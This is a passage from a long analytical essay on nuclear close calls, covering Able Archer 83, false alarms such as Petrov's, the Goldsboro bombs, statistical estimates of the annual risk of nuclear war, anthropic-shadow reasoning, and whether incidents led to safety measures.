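Miles used documents from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet archives and interviews with former Soviet officials. He found no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack or considered striking first. An East German military report described the exercise's scenario in advance and attributed its nuclear escalation to the purpose of the exercise, not to NATO's view of the world situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Soviet listeners monitored an hourly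 test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer was about domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said the Politburo never discussed the exercise.

The popular account also rests on fewer sources than it seems. Miles traced most of it to Gordievsky's recollections, which appeared in four books. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found the telegram.

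Miles's evidence also has gaps. The KGB's archives remain closed, and he accepts that its allies' files are an imperfect substitute. Moscow did not tell East Berlin everything. Andropov was seriously ill and governed from his sickbed, so the Politburo's records could have missed an important discussion. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that most of the people he would have summoned later denied there had been a scare. These answers are reasonable, but they depend on what officials chose to say years afterwards.

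One of Miles's arguments seems to me weaker than he suggests, because it depends on the events of a single day and the dates are too uncertain for that. He writes that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the imaginary war became nuclear, and that frightened leaders would have done the opposite. But elsewhere in the article he dates the nuclear part of the exercise to 7–11 November, and according to the American review, Soviet aircraft were grounded until the 10th. The dates of the whole exercise are also disputed. The British summary gives 2–11 November, Perroots remembered a start on the 3rd, and Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites an American air force report against the longer dates.

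The National Security Archive has the best Soviet evidence for taking the alert seriously. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, said that units with medium-range SS-20 missiles went on "combat alert" and that the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, was almost certainly in his protected command post at the climax of the exercise. But Yesin said commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise, though they could not completely rule out a real strike. He also said the tension was lower than in Cuba in 1962, when he served there. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in Pravda on 19 November that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. He may have meant it, but he was writing for the public during a Soviet campaign against the new American missiles.

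The National Security Archive, which has long argued that the scare was real, accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. The two sides of the debate therefore disagree less than the titles of their publications suggest. Some Soviet forces probably took precautions against an attack their leaders did not expect. The main danger was that American commanders might have responded in kind to precautions they did not understand.

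Some closed records could change this judgement. The order that put the air army in Poland on alert would show what its commanders thought they were preparing for, and whether the General Staff or the political leadership had approved it. The logs of the Soviet missile forces would show whether Yesin remembered the alert correctly. If he did, American intelligence missed part of it. A British report, *The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War Against NATO*, also remains secret, as do most of the intercepts. In 2025, according to the National Security Archive, the State Department removed the 15 pages containing Perroots's memo from its official history, after American courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original. Miles (2021) had kept to his position in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* a month after those pages first appeared.

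### Five false alarms

During Able Archer, people disagreed about what mostly accurate information meant. In the five best-known false alarms, compared in the table, the information itself was wrong. The minutes show roughly how long the supposed missiles would have taken to arrive.

| Alarm | Cause | Minutes available | What caught the error | Was one person's choice decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
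| Thule radar, October 1960 | Radar echoes from the rising moon | 15 to 20 | No other sign of war, and Khrushchev was in New York | No |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Exercise data in the live warning computers | Up to 30 | Satellites and radars showed no launches | No |
| NORAD, June 1980 | A faulty computer chip | 10 to 30 | Screens contradicted one another, and the sensors showed nothing | No |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from high clouds | At most 25 | Petrov's judgement, then silence from the ground radars | Possibly |
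| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Radar operators mistook a research rocket for a missile | About 10 | Radar tracked the rocket away from Russia | Probably not |

In October 1960, the new radar at Thule picked up echoes from the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, received a warning of a massive missile attack, which the computer rated as 99.9 per cent certain. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the deputy commander, asked where Khrushchev was. He was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack unlikely. Many other officers would probably also have looked for some confirmation. The United States still relied mainly on bombers, which could be recalled after takeoff.

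By 1979 that margin was smaller, because the United States had about a thousand land-based missiles that could not be recalled after launch. On 9 November, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Someone had loaded a training scenario into a computer connected to the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected a launch, and declared the alarm false after about six minutes. This check was valuable because the stations' own data did not pass through the computer that held the training scenario.

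A false alarm in June 1980 came from a fault in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to other command posts. The equipment tested the lines by continually reporting zero missiles, and a failing chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with twos. Screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, then many more, then none. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers made so little sense that officers soon suspected a fault, and NORAD confirmed that its sensors had detected nothing. The same chip caused another false alarm three days later.

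Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote in his memoir that one of these two alarms reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski was told in a call at three in the morning that 220 missiles were incoming, and in a second call that the number was 2,200. He was about to telephone the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which suggests 1979, but that year's alarm came later in the Washington morning, and the hour fits June 1980 better. The story is second-hand, and nobody has established its date. If it is accurate, the alarm reached someone more senior than the official accounts suggest, although checks against independent sensors still stopped it before it reached anyone who could order a launch.

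### Petrov's report

Stanislav Petrov is the officer people most often credit with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he commanded the watch at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov's duty was to judge whether the warning was real and report to his superiors, and he had no authority to fire anything.

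Petrov did inform his superiors of the alarm, though popular accounts often get this wrong. By Miles's account, he immediately dismissed it as false, and the General Staff accepted his conclusion straight away. The Conversation says instead that he ignored the warnings, and that his decision not to inform his superiors averted a panicked retaliation. Saying nothing might not have helped in any case. David Hoffman reported in The Washington Post in 1999 that the warning had already gone to the General Staff automatically, because so many launches had appeared at once.

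He later gave several reasons for it. He thought an American first strike would surely involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system had been in service for only about a year, and he did not fully trust it. The operators who watched the satellites' optical images could see no missiles. But he also said he had not been certain and had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the warning would have gone to the General Staff and then to Ustinov, Ogarkov and Andropov. Soviet ground radars could detect missiles once they rose above the horizon, well into their flight, and would have found none. The specialist Pavel Podvig argues that the Soviet Union did not intend to launch on a warning alone and planned to wait for the first explosions. If he is right, several barriers remained after Petrov. But according to an American intelligence report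 released by the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union did have a doctrine of launch on warning and a strong bias towards striking first. In that case, Petrov's report would matter a good deal more.

Miles takes the General Staff's quick agreement as evidence that it did not expect an American attack, since frightened commanders would have challenged a reassuring report. That is plausible, but the quick agreement may also show how much they relied on the officer on watch. Commanders who accept "false alarm" without argument might also accept "attack confirmed", at least until the radars gave them a reason to doubt it. By then they would have had perhaps ten minutes left, with a sick leader, less than four weeks after the airliner was shot down.

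Suppose, using invented numbers, that if Petrov had confirmed the attack, the General Staff would have recommended retaliation before hearing from the radars one time in ten, and the leadership would have agreed one time in ten. The chance of war after a confirmation would then have been 1 in 100. If half the officers who might have been on duty would have confirmed the attack, the false alarm carried a 1 in 200 risk of war before anyone knew who was on shift. On these numbers, Petrov removed a serious danger, but war would have been unlikely even without him. The risk would be higher if the later barriers were likely to fail together.

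Petrov deserves credit for sound judgement under severe pressure. The popular version of the story gives him too much credit, because it assumes that everyone above him would have judged wrongly.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about it weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea, possibly one meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device that connects the president to his commanders, for the first time. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

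The 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm is the only one of the five known to have reached a head of state, but it was probably less serious than that suggests. Relations with the United States were fairly good, a single missile was an unlikely first strike, and continuing radar data was correcting the mistake. Some specialists doubt that the nuclear briefcase played any real part, and Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had reasons to show that he was in command. The incident is worrying mainly because it shows how an ordinary clerical failure can use up most of a president's decision time.

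### The bombs at Goldsboro

A nuclear weapon can also come close to exploding when nobody suspects an attack. On the night of 23–24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a fuel leak. Three of the eight crew died. Each bomb had a yield of nearly four megatons, more than 200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The break-up pulled on the bombs' release mechanisms much as a deliberate drop would. One bomb went through most of its arming sequence. Its parachute opened, its timers ran, and it sent a firing signal when it hit the ground. The signal did not set off the bomb, because a switch controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe". Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for such mechanisms, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that only this simple low-voltage switch had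 prevented a major catastrophe in the United States, and thought a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed it.

The second bomb fell without an open parachute and buried itself in a muddy field. Investigators found that the switch that had protected the first bomb was in the "arm" position in this one, apparently because of the impact, but other steps in the second bomb's sequence had not taken place. Designers include several barriers so that at least one will hold, and at least one did in both bombs, but they had not planned for a crash to get through nearly all of them at once.

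The Goldsboro accident came extremely close to a nuclear detonation but was much further from nuclear war, because an explosion would not necessarily have started one. Kennedy had been president for four days, there was no acute crisis, and the air force would have known that one of its own bombers was missing.

### Which incidents remain close

Goldsboro is the best-supported near miss, because the case for it rests on physical evidence and a technical review rather than on guesses about what frightened people would have done. Petrov's alarm comes next. The warning was false, it came at a very bad time, and a person had to reject it before radar could show that no missiles were coming. But how close it came to causing a nuclear strike depends on Soviet launch procedures that remain partly secret. I would rank Able Archer somewhat lower, since the best available evidence suggests that Soviet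 leaders never expected an attack, although the alert was real and the reasons for it are uncertain.

The other four alarms seem to have come less close to nuclear war. In 1979 and 1980 the independent sensors worked as intended, in 1960 most of the response could have been recalled, and in 1995 the radar that raised the alarm also ended it. The same alarms would have been much more dangerous in October 1962. The evidence for premise 3 is therefore mixed. Ordinary procedures stopped most of the false alarms without any heroism, but it was luck that the alarms happened in quiet weeks.

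Like the published lists of close calls, this ranking is probably incomplete, especially for countries other than the United States. After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and reported that NORAD had needed to evaluate about 150 alarms as possible attacks in eighteen months. No comparable Soviet figure exists. Petrov's story became known only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and his former commander was free to talk about it. China, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea have not had a similar period of openness.

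Some incidents become public because a government cannot hide them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, where it landed without killing anyone. Both governments had to acknowledge it because it had crossed the border. If it had landed in an Indian desert, the rest of the world might never have heard of it.

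## What eight decades without nuclear war can prove

Premise 3 has a simple defence that avoids the arguments over Petrov and B-59. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so whatever has prevented their use must be fairly dependable. The strength of this defence depends on the annual risk, the probability that a nuclear war begins in a given year.

### The bare record

If the annual risk is p, and stays the same every year, the chance of getting through 81 years is (1 − p)⁸¹.

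| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Eight decades without nuclear war are good evidence against a very high annual risk. If the risk had been 10 per cent a year, the world would have had about one chance in 5,000 of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. But the record does little to distinguish between the lower estimates that people argue about. It is about twice as likely at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, so someone who thought those two equally likely in 1945 should now give the lower one a probability of about 68 per cent. She would need roughly 330 years without nuclear war, counted from 1945, to favour it by twenty to one.

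Over the next 81 years, an annual risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to an 8 per cent chance of nuclear war, and an annual risk of 1 per cent to a 56 per cent chance. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, humanity had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war until now, which didn't take much luck, but a war before 2107 is still more likely than not. Showing that humanity wasn't very lucky is therefore not enough to defend premise 3.

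Laplace's rule of succession gives one estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Counting each year as a trial, 81 years with no nuclear war give a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent, for the coming year.

The rule assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect another's. It also assumes that, before seeing any evidence, a person thinks every annual risk between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. That would have been a strange view to hold in 1945, because it implies an even chance of nuclear war in the first year and only a one in 82 chance of the peace that followed. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a common alternative that gives more weight to risks near 0 and 100 per cent. Like the rule's assumption, it is meant to represent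 ignorance, but it produces an answer of 0.6 per cent, half the rule's figure.

The answer also depends on whether 1945 counts as a trial in which the event happened. If it does, the rule gives 2/84, or 2.4 per cent. But Japan had no nuclear weapons and did not know that the United States had any, and Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) says the relevance of that case today is very doubtful.

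### Estimates from crises

A count of years without nuclear war leaves out how close each year came to one. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter published in 2021, Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. The coin has always landed on tails, but in 1962 it teetered on its edge first, and Hellman thinks an estimate of the risk should use that information.

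His model is the Concorde. Before July 2000 the supersonic airliner had never had a fatal accident. Then a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had already been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have multiplied those rates by the chances of a fire and a crash, estimated from other aircraft, and recognised the danger before the accident.

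Hellman tried the same method on nuclear war in 2008, looking only at crises over Cuba. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he used these estimates:

- Events that could start such a crisis happen at a rate of 6 per cent a year.
- Such an event leads to a major crisis 33 per cent of the time.
- A major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon 10 to 50 per cent of the time.

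Multiplying the estimates together gives an annual risk of about 0.2 to 1 per cent. In his summary of the work, Hellman compared the danger from a failure of deterrence to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, equivalent to 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. This second range is probably lower because one nuclear explosion would not necessarily start a full-scale war. Hellman regarded it as a lower bound because he had considered only one way for deterrence to fail.

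By 2021 he had simplified the method, reasoning that fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias. He put the annual risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 per cent, with a range of a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. He thought 10 per cent was too high because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, which he dates from 1955. He thought 0.1 per cent was too low because it implied that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a nuclear war became likely. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and he expected at least one to end in nuclear war.

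This lower bound depends on how dangerous a single crisis is. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance of war over a thousand years, and fifteen crises would produce the same total if each had a 6 to 7 per cent chance of leading to war. Hellman cites McGeorge Bundy's estimate that the risk in 1962 was one in 100. Bundy's figure gives an annual risk from such crises of 0.015 per cent (1/66 × 1/100), while the lower of Kennedy's two figures, one in three, gives 0.5 per cent, assuming he meant nuclear war. People who disagree about how dangerous October 1962 was will therefore disagree about the annual risk, even if they accept Hellman's arithmetic.

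Some of Hellman's inputs are very rough. He suggests that if reports about B-59 are right, a 25 per cent chance that its crew would have fired the nuclear torpedo is not unreasonable, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American general's order because he thought it might start a war with Russia. Hellman's first estimate is a 50 per cent chance that the British general would have agreed with the American, because one of two senior officers thought the risk worth taking, but two officers are too small a sample for estimating what a third would do.

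After Russia invaded Ukraine, Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette. He wrote that the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before the war, and now once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, that raises the annual risk from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent. The absence of a nuclear strike since then is only weak evidence against his estimate, because even four years at the higher rate would leave a 48 per cent chance of no strike.

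### Estimates from false alarms

False alarms are more frequent than crises, so there is more to count. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how often American or Russian leaders would launch missiles because they mistakenly believed an attack was under way. Their model follows an alarm through the American procedure, and assumes that the Russian one is similar:

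1. A sensor reports a possible launch, and officers hold a "missile display conference". The United States had between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983.
2. If a different kind of sensor confirms the report, they hold a "threat assessment conference". In those years there were either none or two.
3. If they have high confidence in the warning, they hold a "missile attack conference", and the president decides whether to fire. Barrett and colleagues knew of no American case, but they treated the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as a Russian equivalent.

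The chance that a leader fires at the third step is the hardest to estimate, because no leader has done so. For probabilities of this kind, Barrett and colleagues used the assumption behind Laplace's rule, that every value is equally likely beforehand. If one leader has faced such an alarm and held back, this gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader fires (1/(1 + 2)). Few people would believe the chance was that high in a quiet year like 1995. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the weaknesses of their approach may be most obvious at this step.

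They ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs and got a median annual risk of 0.9 per cent, with 90 per cent of the results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent. They also checked the model against the record of 37 years without an accidental war of this kind, which at the usual 95 per cent confidence level rules out only annual risks above 8 per cent. The same test applied to 81 years would rule out annual risks above 3.6 per cent.

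Their median is close to Hellman's 1 per cent, but the agreement is weaker support than it appears because they took the frequency of crises from his work. His figure also covers every cause of nuclear war, while theirs covers only false alarms. Their alarm rates were about thirty years old, because NORAD had published none since the mid-1980s. The model may leave out many ways for things to go wrong, which would make its estimate too low, but several of its inputs are probably too high.

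It is more useful for comparing policies. For example, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. The comparison can still be valid when the absolute figures are far off, if the error affects both estimates about equally.

### Sixty incidents

Baum and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to model or quantify the probability of nuclear war and found remarkably few. They declined to add their own estimate, which they thought would require considerable guesswork, but their sixty incidents allow a rough calculation. If each of the 59 besides the Second World War had an independent 1 per cent chance of escalating to nuclear war, the chance that none would do so was 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it was 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 per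 cent.

The incidents were not equally dangerous. Suppose 54 of them each had a 0.1 per cent chance of escalating and the other five each had a 10 per cent chance. The chance of survival would be 56 per cent, almost the same as if every incident had a 1 per cent chance of escalating. A sceptic like Tertrais could strike most of the list without changing that figure much, as long as the worst five stayed on it.

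If a historian found another 59 incidents in closed archives, and each also had a 1 per cent chance of escalating, the chance of surviving all 118 would fall to 31 per cent. But none of the new incidents escalated either, which is a reason to think that 1 per cent is too high. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that an incident escalates is 1/61 after 59 incidents without escalation and 1/120 after 118. Multiplied by the number of incidents per year, both give an annual risk of 1.2 per cent, the same as when the rule is applied only to the number of years without nuclear war. Counting incidents therefore adds information only if the chance of escalation is estimated from something else, such as how many barriers to escalation were left.

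All these sums wrongly treat the incidents as independent. Baum and colleagues list the Cuban missile crisis and the B-59 incident separately, although the B-59 incident happened during the crisis. A crisis can also cause false alarms, because nervous operators watch their screens more closely and both sides move forces around. The United States held six threat assessment conferences in the seven years from 1977 to 1983. At that rate, a crisis lasting three weeks would have about a 5 per cent chance of coinciding with one. If the crisis made such alarms ten times as frequent, the chance would rise to about 40 per cent. Barrett and colleagues assumed that most of the variables in their model were uncorrelated, so their results may understate the danger of a false alarm during a crisis.

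Dependence can also make survival more likely. An average escalation risk of 5 per cent per incident might reflect two equally likely possibilities, one in which leaders and procedures are so robust that no incident ever escalates, and another in which each incident has a 10 per cent chance of escalating. The chance of surviving all 59 incidents is then 50 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent it would be if the incidents were independent. After surviving them, an observer should be almost certain of the robust possibility. This conclusion depends heavily on the alternative, because if it were a 1 per cent chance per incident instead of 10, the observer should be only about 64 per cent confident.

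### Expert surveys

Another way to estimate the risk is to ask people who study it. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among a sample of the American public.

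The median participant reported spending nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Less worried participants tended to cite the long success of deterrence, so their forecasts rest partly on the same 81 years without nuclear war. More worried participants cited current wars, new weapons and the decline of arms control. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

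The median expert in the survey also thought that six policies together would halve the risk. The two most popular were linking the leaders of all nuclear states through a secure communications network and having each state review its safeguards against accidental use. The median expert gave each of these two only a 15 per cent chance of being adopted.

Williams and colleagues also gathered earlier surveys, which asked about different events.

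| Year | Respondents | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 79 proliferation and security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015 | 50 security experts | A nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2022 | 12 experts on catastrophic risks | Death of at least 10% of humanity from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
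| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Project for Study of the 21st Century's *PS21 survey experts see increased risk of nuclear war* (2015) itself gives an overall figure of 6.8 per cent for the 2015 poll. The 2005 forecast is much higher than the others partly because it covered any nuclear attack, and 79 per cent of respondents expected terrorists to carry it out. Barrett and colleagues also suspect that the design of that survey pushed the answers up. The ten years passed without an attack, which was the likely outcome even under a forecast of 20 per cent.

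The risk estimates in the recent surveys are lower than Hellman's. If the annual risk had been 0.25 per cent since 1945, humanity would have had an 82 per cent chance of reaching the present without such a war. But the 2024 survey question set a threshold of 10 million deaths, so a war that killed 100,000 people would not have counted.

Medians also hide much disagreement. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that someone in London would die from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. Their answers ranged from about one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment. When estimates vary this much, the average depends almost entirely on the highest one, whose exact size doesn't affect the median.

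Carnegie's researchers wanted to know how much experts and skilled forecasters disagree about particular crises, and whether forecasting can help identify the reasons. In 2024 they held three workshops with 36 experts and forecasters and gave each group four imaginary crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance that it would escalate from each threshold to the next. The thresholds ranged from 100 further deaths through a nuclear alert to nuclear attacks. Participants discussed each step before submitting their estimates but did not share the numbers with each other. The researchers found an "extraordinary level of uncertainty", which they attributed mainly to deep disagreement about how escalation works, for example about whether an adversary would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after the 100 further deaths.

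It is hard to tell which nuclear forecasters are right because, unlike weather forecasters, they have no long series of results to check their forecasts against. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Carnegie cites, American intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew from the city that November, so the estimate was never tested. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Scouras (2021) concludes that all existing estimates are of questionable validity because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis. He also warns that people are poor at judging how uncertain their own estimates are.

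### Predictable recklessness and an unknown filter

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who posts on LessWrong as Buck, conceded that he would have lost a bet on the outcome of the nuclear age. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented on Shlegeris's post that the optimist in it mostly represented his own views. The two agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what to infer from them.

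Shlegeris's best argument is about how to score predictions. In *How good is humanity at coordination?* he guesses that in 1945 he might have given a 30 per cent chance to nobody using a nuclear weapon in war. He considers this a small mistake, because things with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often. He would also have given about 30 per cent to various reckless acts that governments later committed, and he thinks an optimist would have given them about 5 per cent.

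Suppose the optimist had put the chance of the good outcome at 90 per cent, a figure Shlegeris does not give. The outcome then favours the optimist by three to one (90/30). But each reckless act favours Shlegeris by six to one (30/5), so two such acts, if independent, would put him ahead by twelve to one overall. A commenter objected that Shlegeris would have lost some bets about conduct too, since governments also signed arms control treaties and persuaded South Africa and Libya to give up their nuclear programmes.

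Shah's best reply is that Shlegeris may be better at predicting recklessness, but the score doesn't measure how often recklessness ends in disaster, which is what Shah wanted to know. Since really bad failures have not happened, Shah infers that some "filter" makes them unlikely. He admits that nobody knows what the filter is, but he doesn't treat that as evidence about whether it exists. When Shlegeris says there is no particular reason why a failure could not have been much worse, Shah answers that there probably was a reason that neither of them has found.

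He also said he would think the filter much weaker if COVID-19 turned out to have come from a failure of biosecurity. He applied the idea mainly to accidents, because almost everyone wants to prevent them but some people may want a conflict. He treated the Second World War, which killed about 2 per cent of humanity, as the strongest example against his position.

Shah has the better argument about the past, especially against someone who thinks the false alarms were very dangerous. If each of 59 incidents looked as if it had a 10 per cent chance of escalating, a hidden barrier is a more plausible explanation than luck for why none did. The inference is weaker for someone who always thought the chances were about 1 per cent, because survival would then have been unsurprising. The argument mostly doesn't cover deliberate war, which was a large part of the danger in 1962.

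Shlegeris has a good answer about the future, which is that a government could accidentally remove a filter that nobody can identify. For example, if the filter was the half hour that a missile takes to arrive, faster missiles would weaken it without anyone noticing. Premise 3 requires causes that people can rely on again, and they can't rely on a cause without some idea of what it is.

### Observation selection effects

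Another commenter on the post challenged Shah by pointing out that if a nuclear war had killed nearly everyone, hardly anyone would be alive to notice that the filter had failed. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only survivors can examine the record.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in their 2010 paper *Anthropic Shadow*. They argued that people will underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that tend to destroy observers, such as very large asteroid impacts, because the worst ones cannot appear in any observer's recent past. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability P, and that if it happens, observers exist afterwards with probability Q. Among all the histories that contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in them is

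PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, the share is about 9 per cent. Observers who used that share as their estimate would understate the risk by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, they would almost never find a catastrophe in their past, however likely one had been.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He denies that the histories nobody could observe introduce a bias like ordinary survivorship bias. He argues that a person should reason from all her evidence, including the fact that there are people at all, which was less likely if the risk was high. The philosopher John Leslie makes a similar point with a story about a firing squad. A prisoner whose executioners all miss could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. If Thomas is right,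 the survival chances at the start of this section need no correction, even for a war that would have killed everyone.

The disagreement is partly about how to reason from one's own existence, for which philosophers have two main rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if she were a random member of some group of observers who exist. Under the self-indication assumption, she also treats her existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. A commenter on Shlegeris's post used illustrative numbers to show how much the two rules' conclusions can differ. The example starts with two hypotheses about humanity, each given a probability of 50 per cent.

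| | Everyone survives | Only 5% of people survive | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity is relatively competent | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Humanity is less competent | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The commenter then supposed that an observer finds herself in a world where everyone survived, and that the relevant observers are everyone alive in the present year across all possible outcomes.

Under the self-sampling assumption, she asks what share of observers would see such a world. If humanity is competent, the share is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 99 per cent. If humanity is less competent, it is still 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 91 per cent, because the dead don't count as observers and worlds with few survivors contain few observers. She was likely to see a good outcome either way, so her belief in human competence rises only from 50 to about 52 per cent.

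Under the self-indication assumption, she also considers that many more people would be alive if humanity were competent. The two steps together favour competence by 0.7 to 0.1, or seven to one, which raises her belief in it to 87.5 per cent. She would get the same answer by ignoring selection effects and comparing how likely the outcome she sees is under each hypothesis.

The first result depends on who is included in the group of observers. The commenter noted that including everyone who has ever lived nearly closes the gap. About fourteen people have died for each person now alive, and those earlier people existed whether or not their descendants were competent. Including them raises the figure under the self-sampling assumption from 52 per cent to about 87. There is no obvious principle for deciding whom to include, which the commenter considered a reason to distrust arguments that depend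 on this assumption.

Much of the dispute may not matter for nuclear war. Shah pointed out that the selection effect is small when most people would survive a war, because the survivors would be there to record it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a competent humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war and a less competent one has a 30 per cent chance. If the war would kill a quarter of humanity, an observer who sees no war should raise her belief in competence from 50 per cent to 75 per cent under the self-indication assumption, and to 72 per cent under the self-sampling assumption, counting only people alive now. If the war would leave only one person in twenty alive, the figures are 75 and 53 per cent.

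The size of the effect therefore depends on how many people a nuclear war would have killed, and especially on how many would have starved if smoke from burning cities had blocked the sun. According to a commenter on the post, Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, said in a podcast that selection effects change the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two.

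## Whether close calls made nuclear weapons safer

Most estimates of the risk of nuclear war treat it as constant from year to year. If governments learned from their close calls, the risk should have fallen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual risk was 3 per cent in 1946 and halved every ten years. The chance of getting through the first 80 years would have been about 55 per cent. A constant annual risk of 0.75 per cent gives the same chance, but by the eighth decade the constant risk is about thirty times the falling one.

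Survival alone therefore cannot show whether anyone learned. Lindblom's method works only if errors lead to corrections, so a defender of muddling through has to show that specific incidents led to specific changes. The case is strong when the change fixed what had gone wrong and nobody was about to make it anyway. The table rates the measures that people most often credit to close calls.

| Measure | Incident usually credited | Time between them | Evidence of a causal link |
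|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | 10 months | Strong |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | 9 months | Moderate |
| Coded locks on American weapons in Europe, ordered in 1962 | Goldsboro and other accidents | 17 months after Goldsboro | Weak |
| End of airborne alert, 1968 | Palomares and Thule crashes | 2 years after Palomares, days after Thule | Strong |
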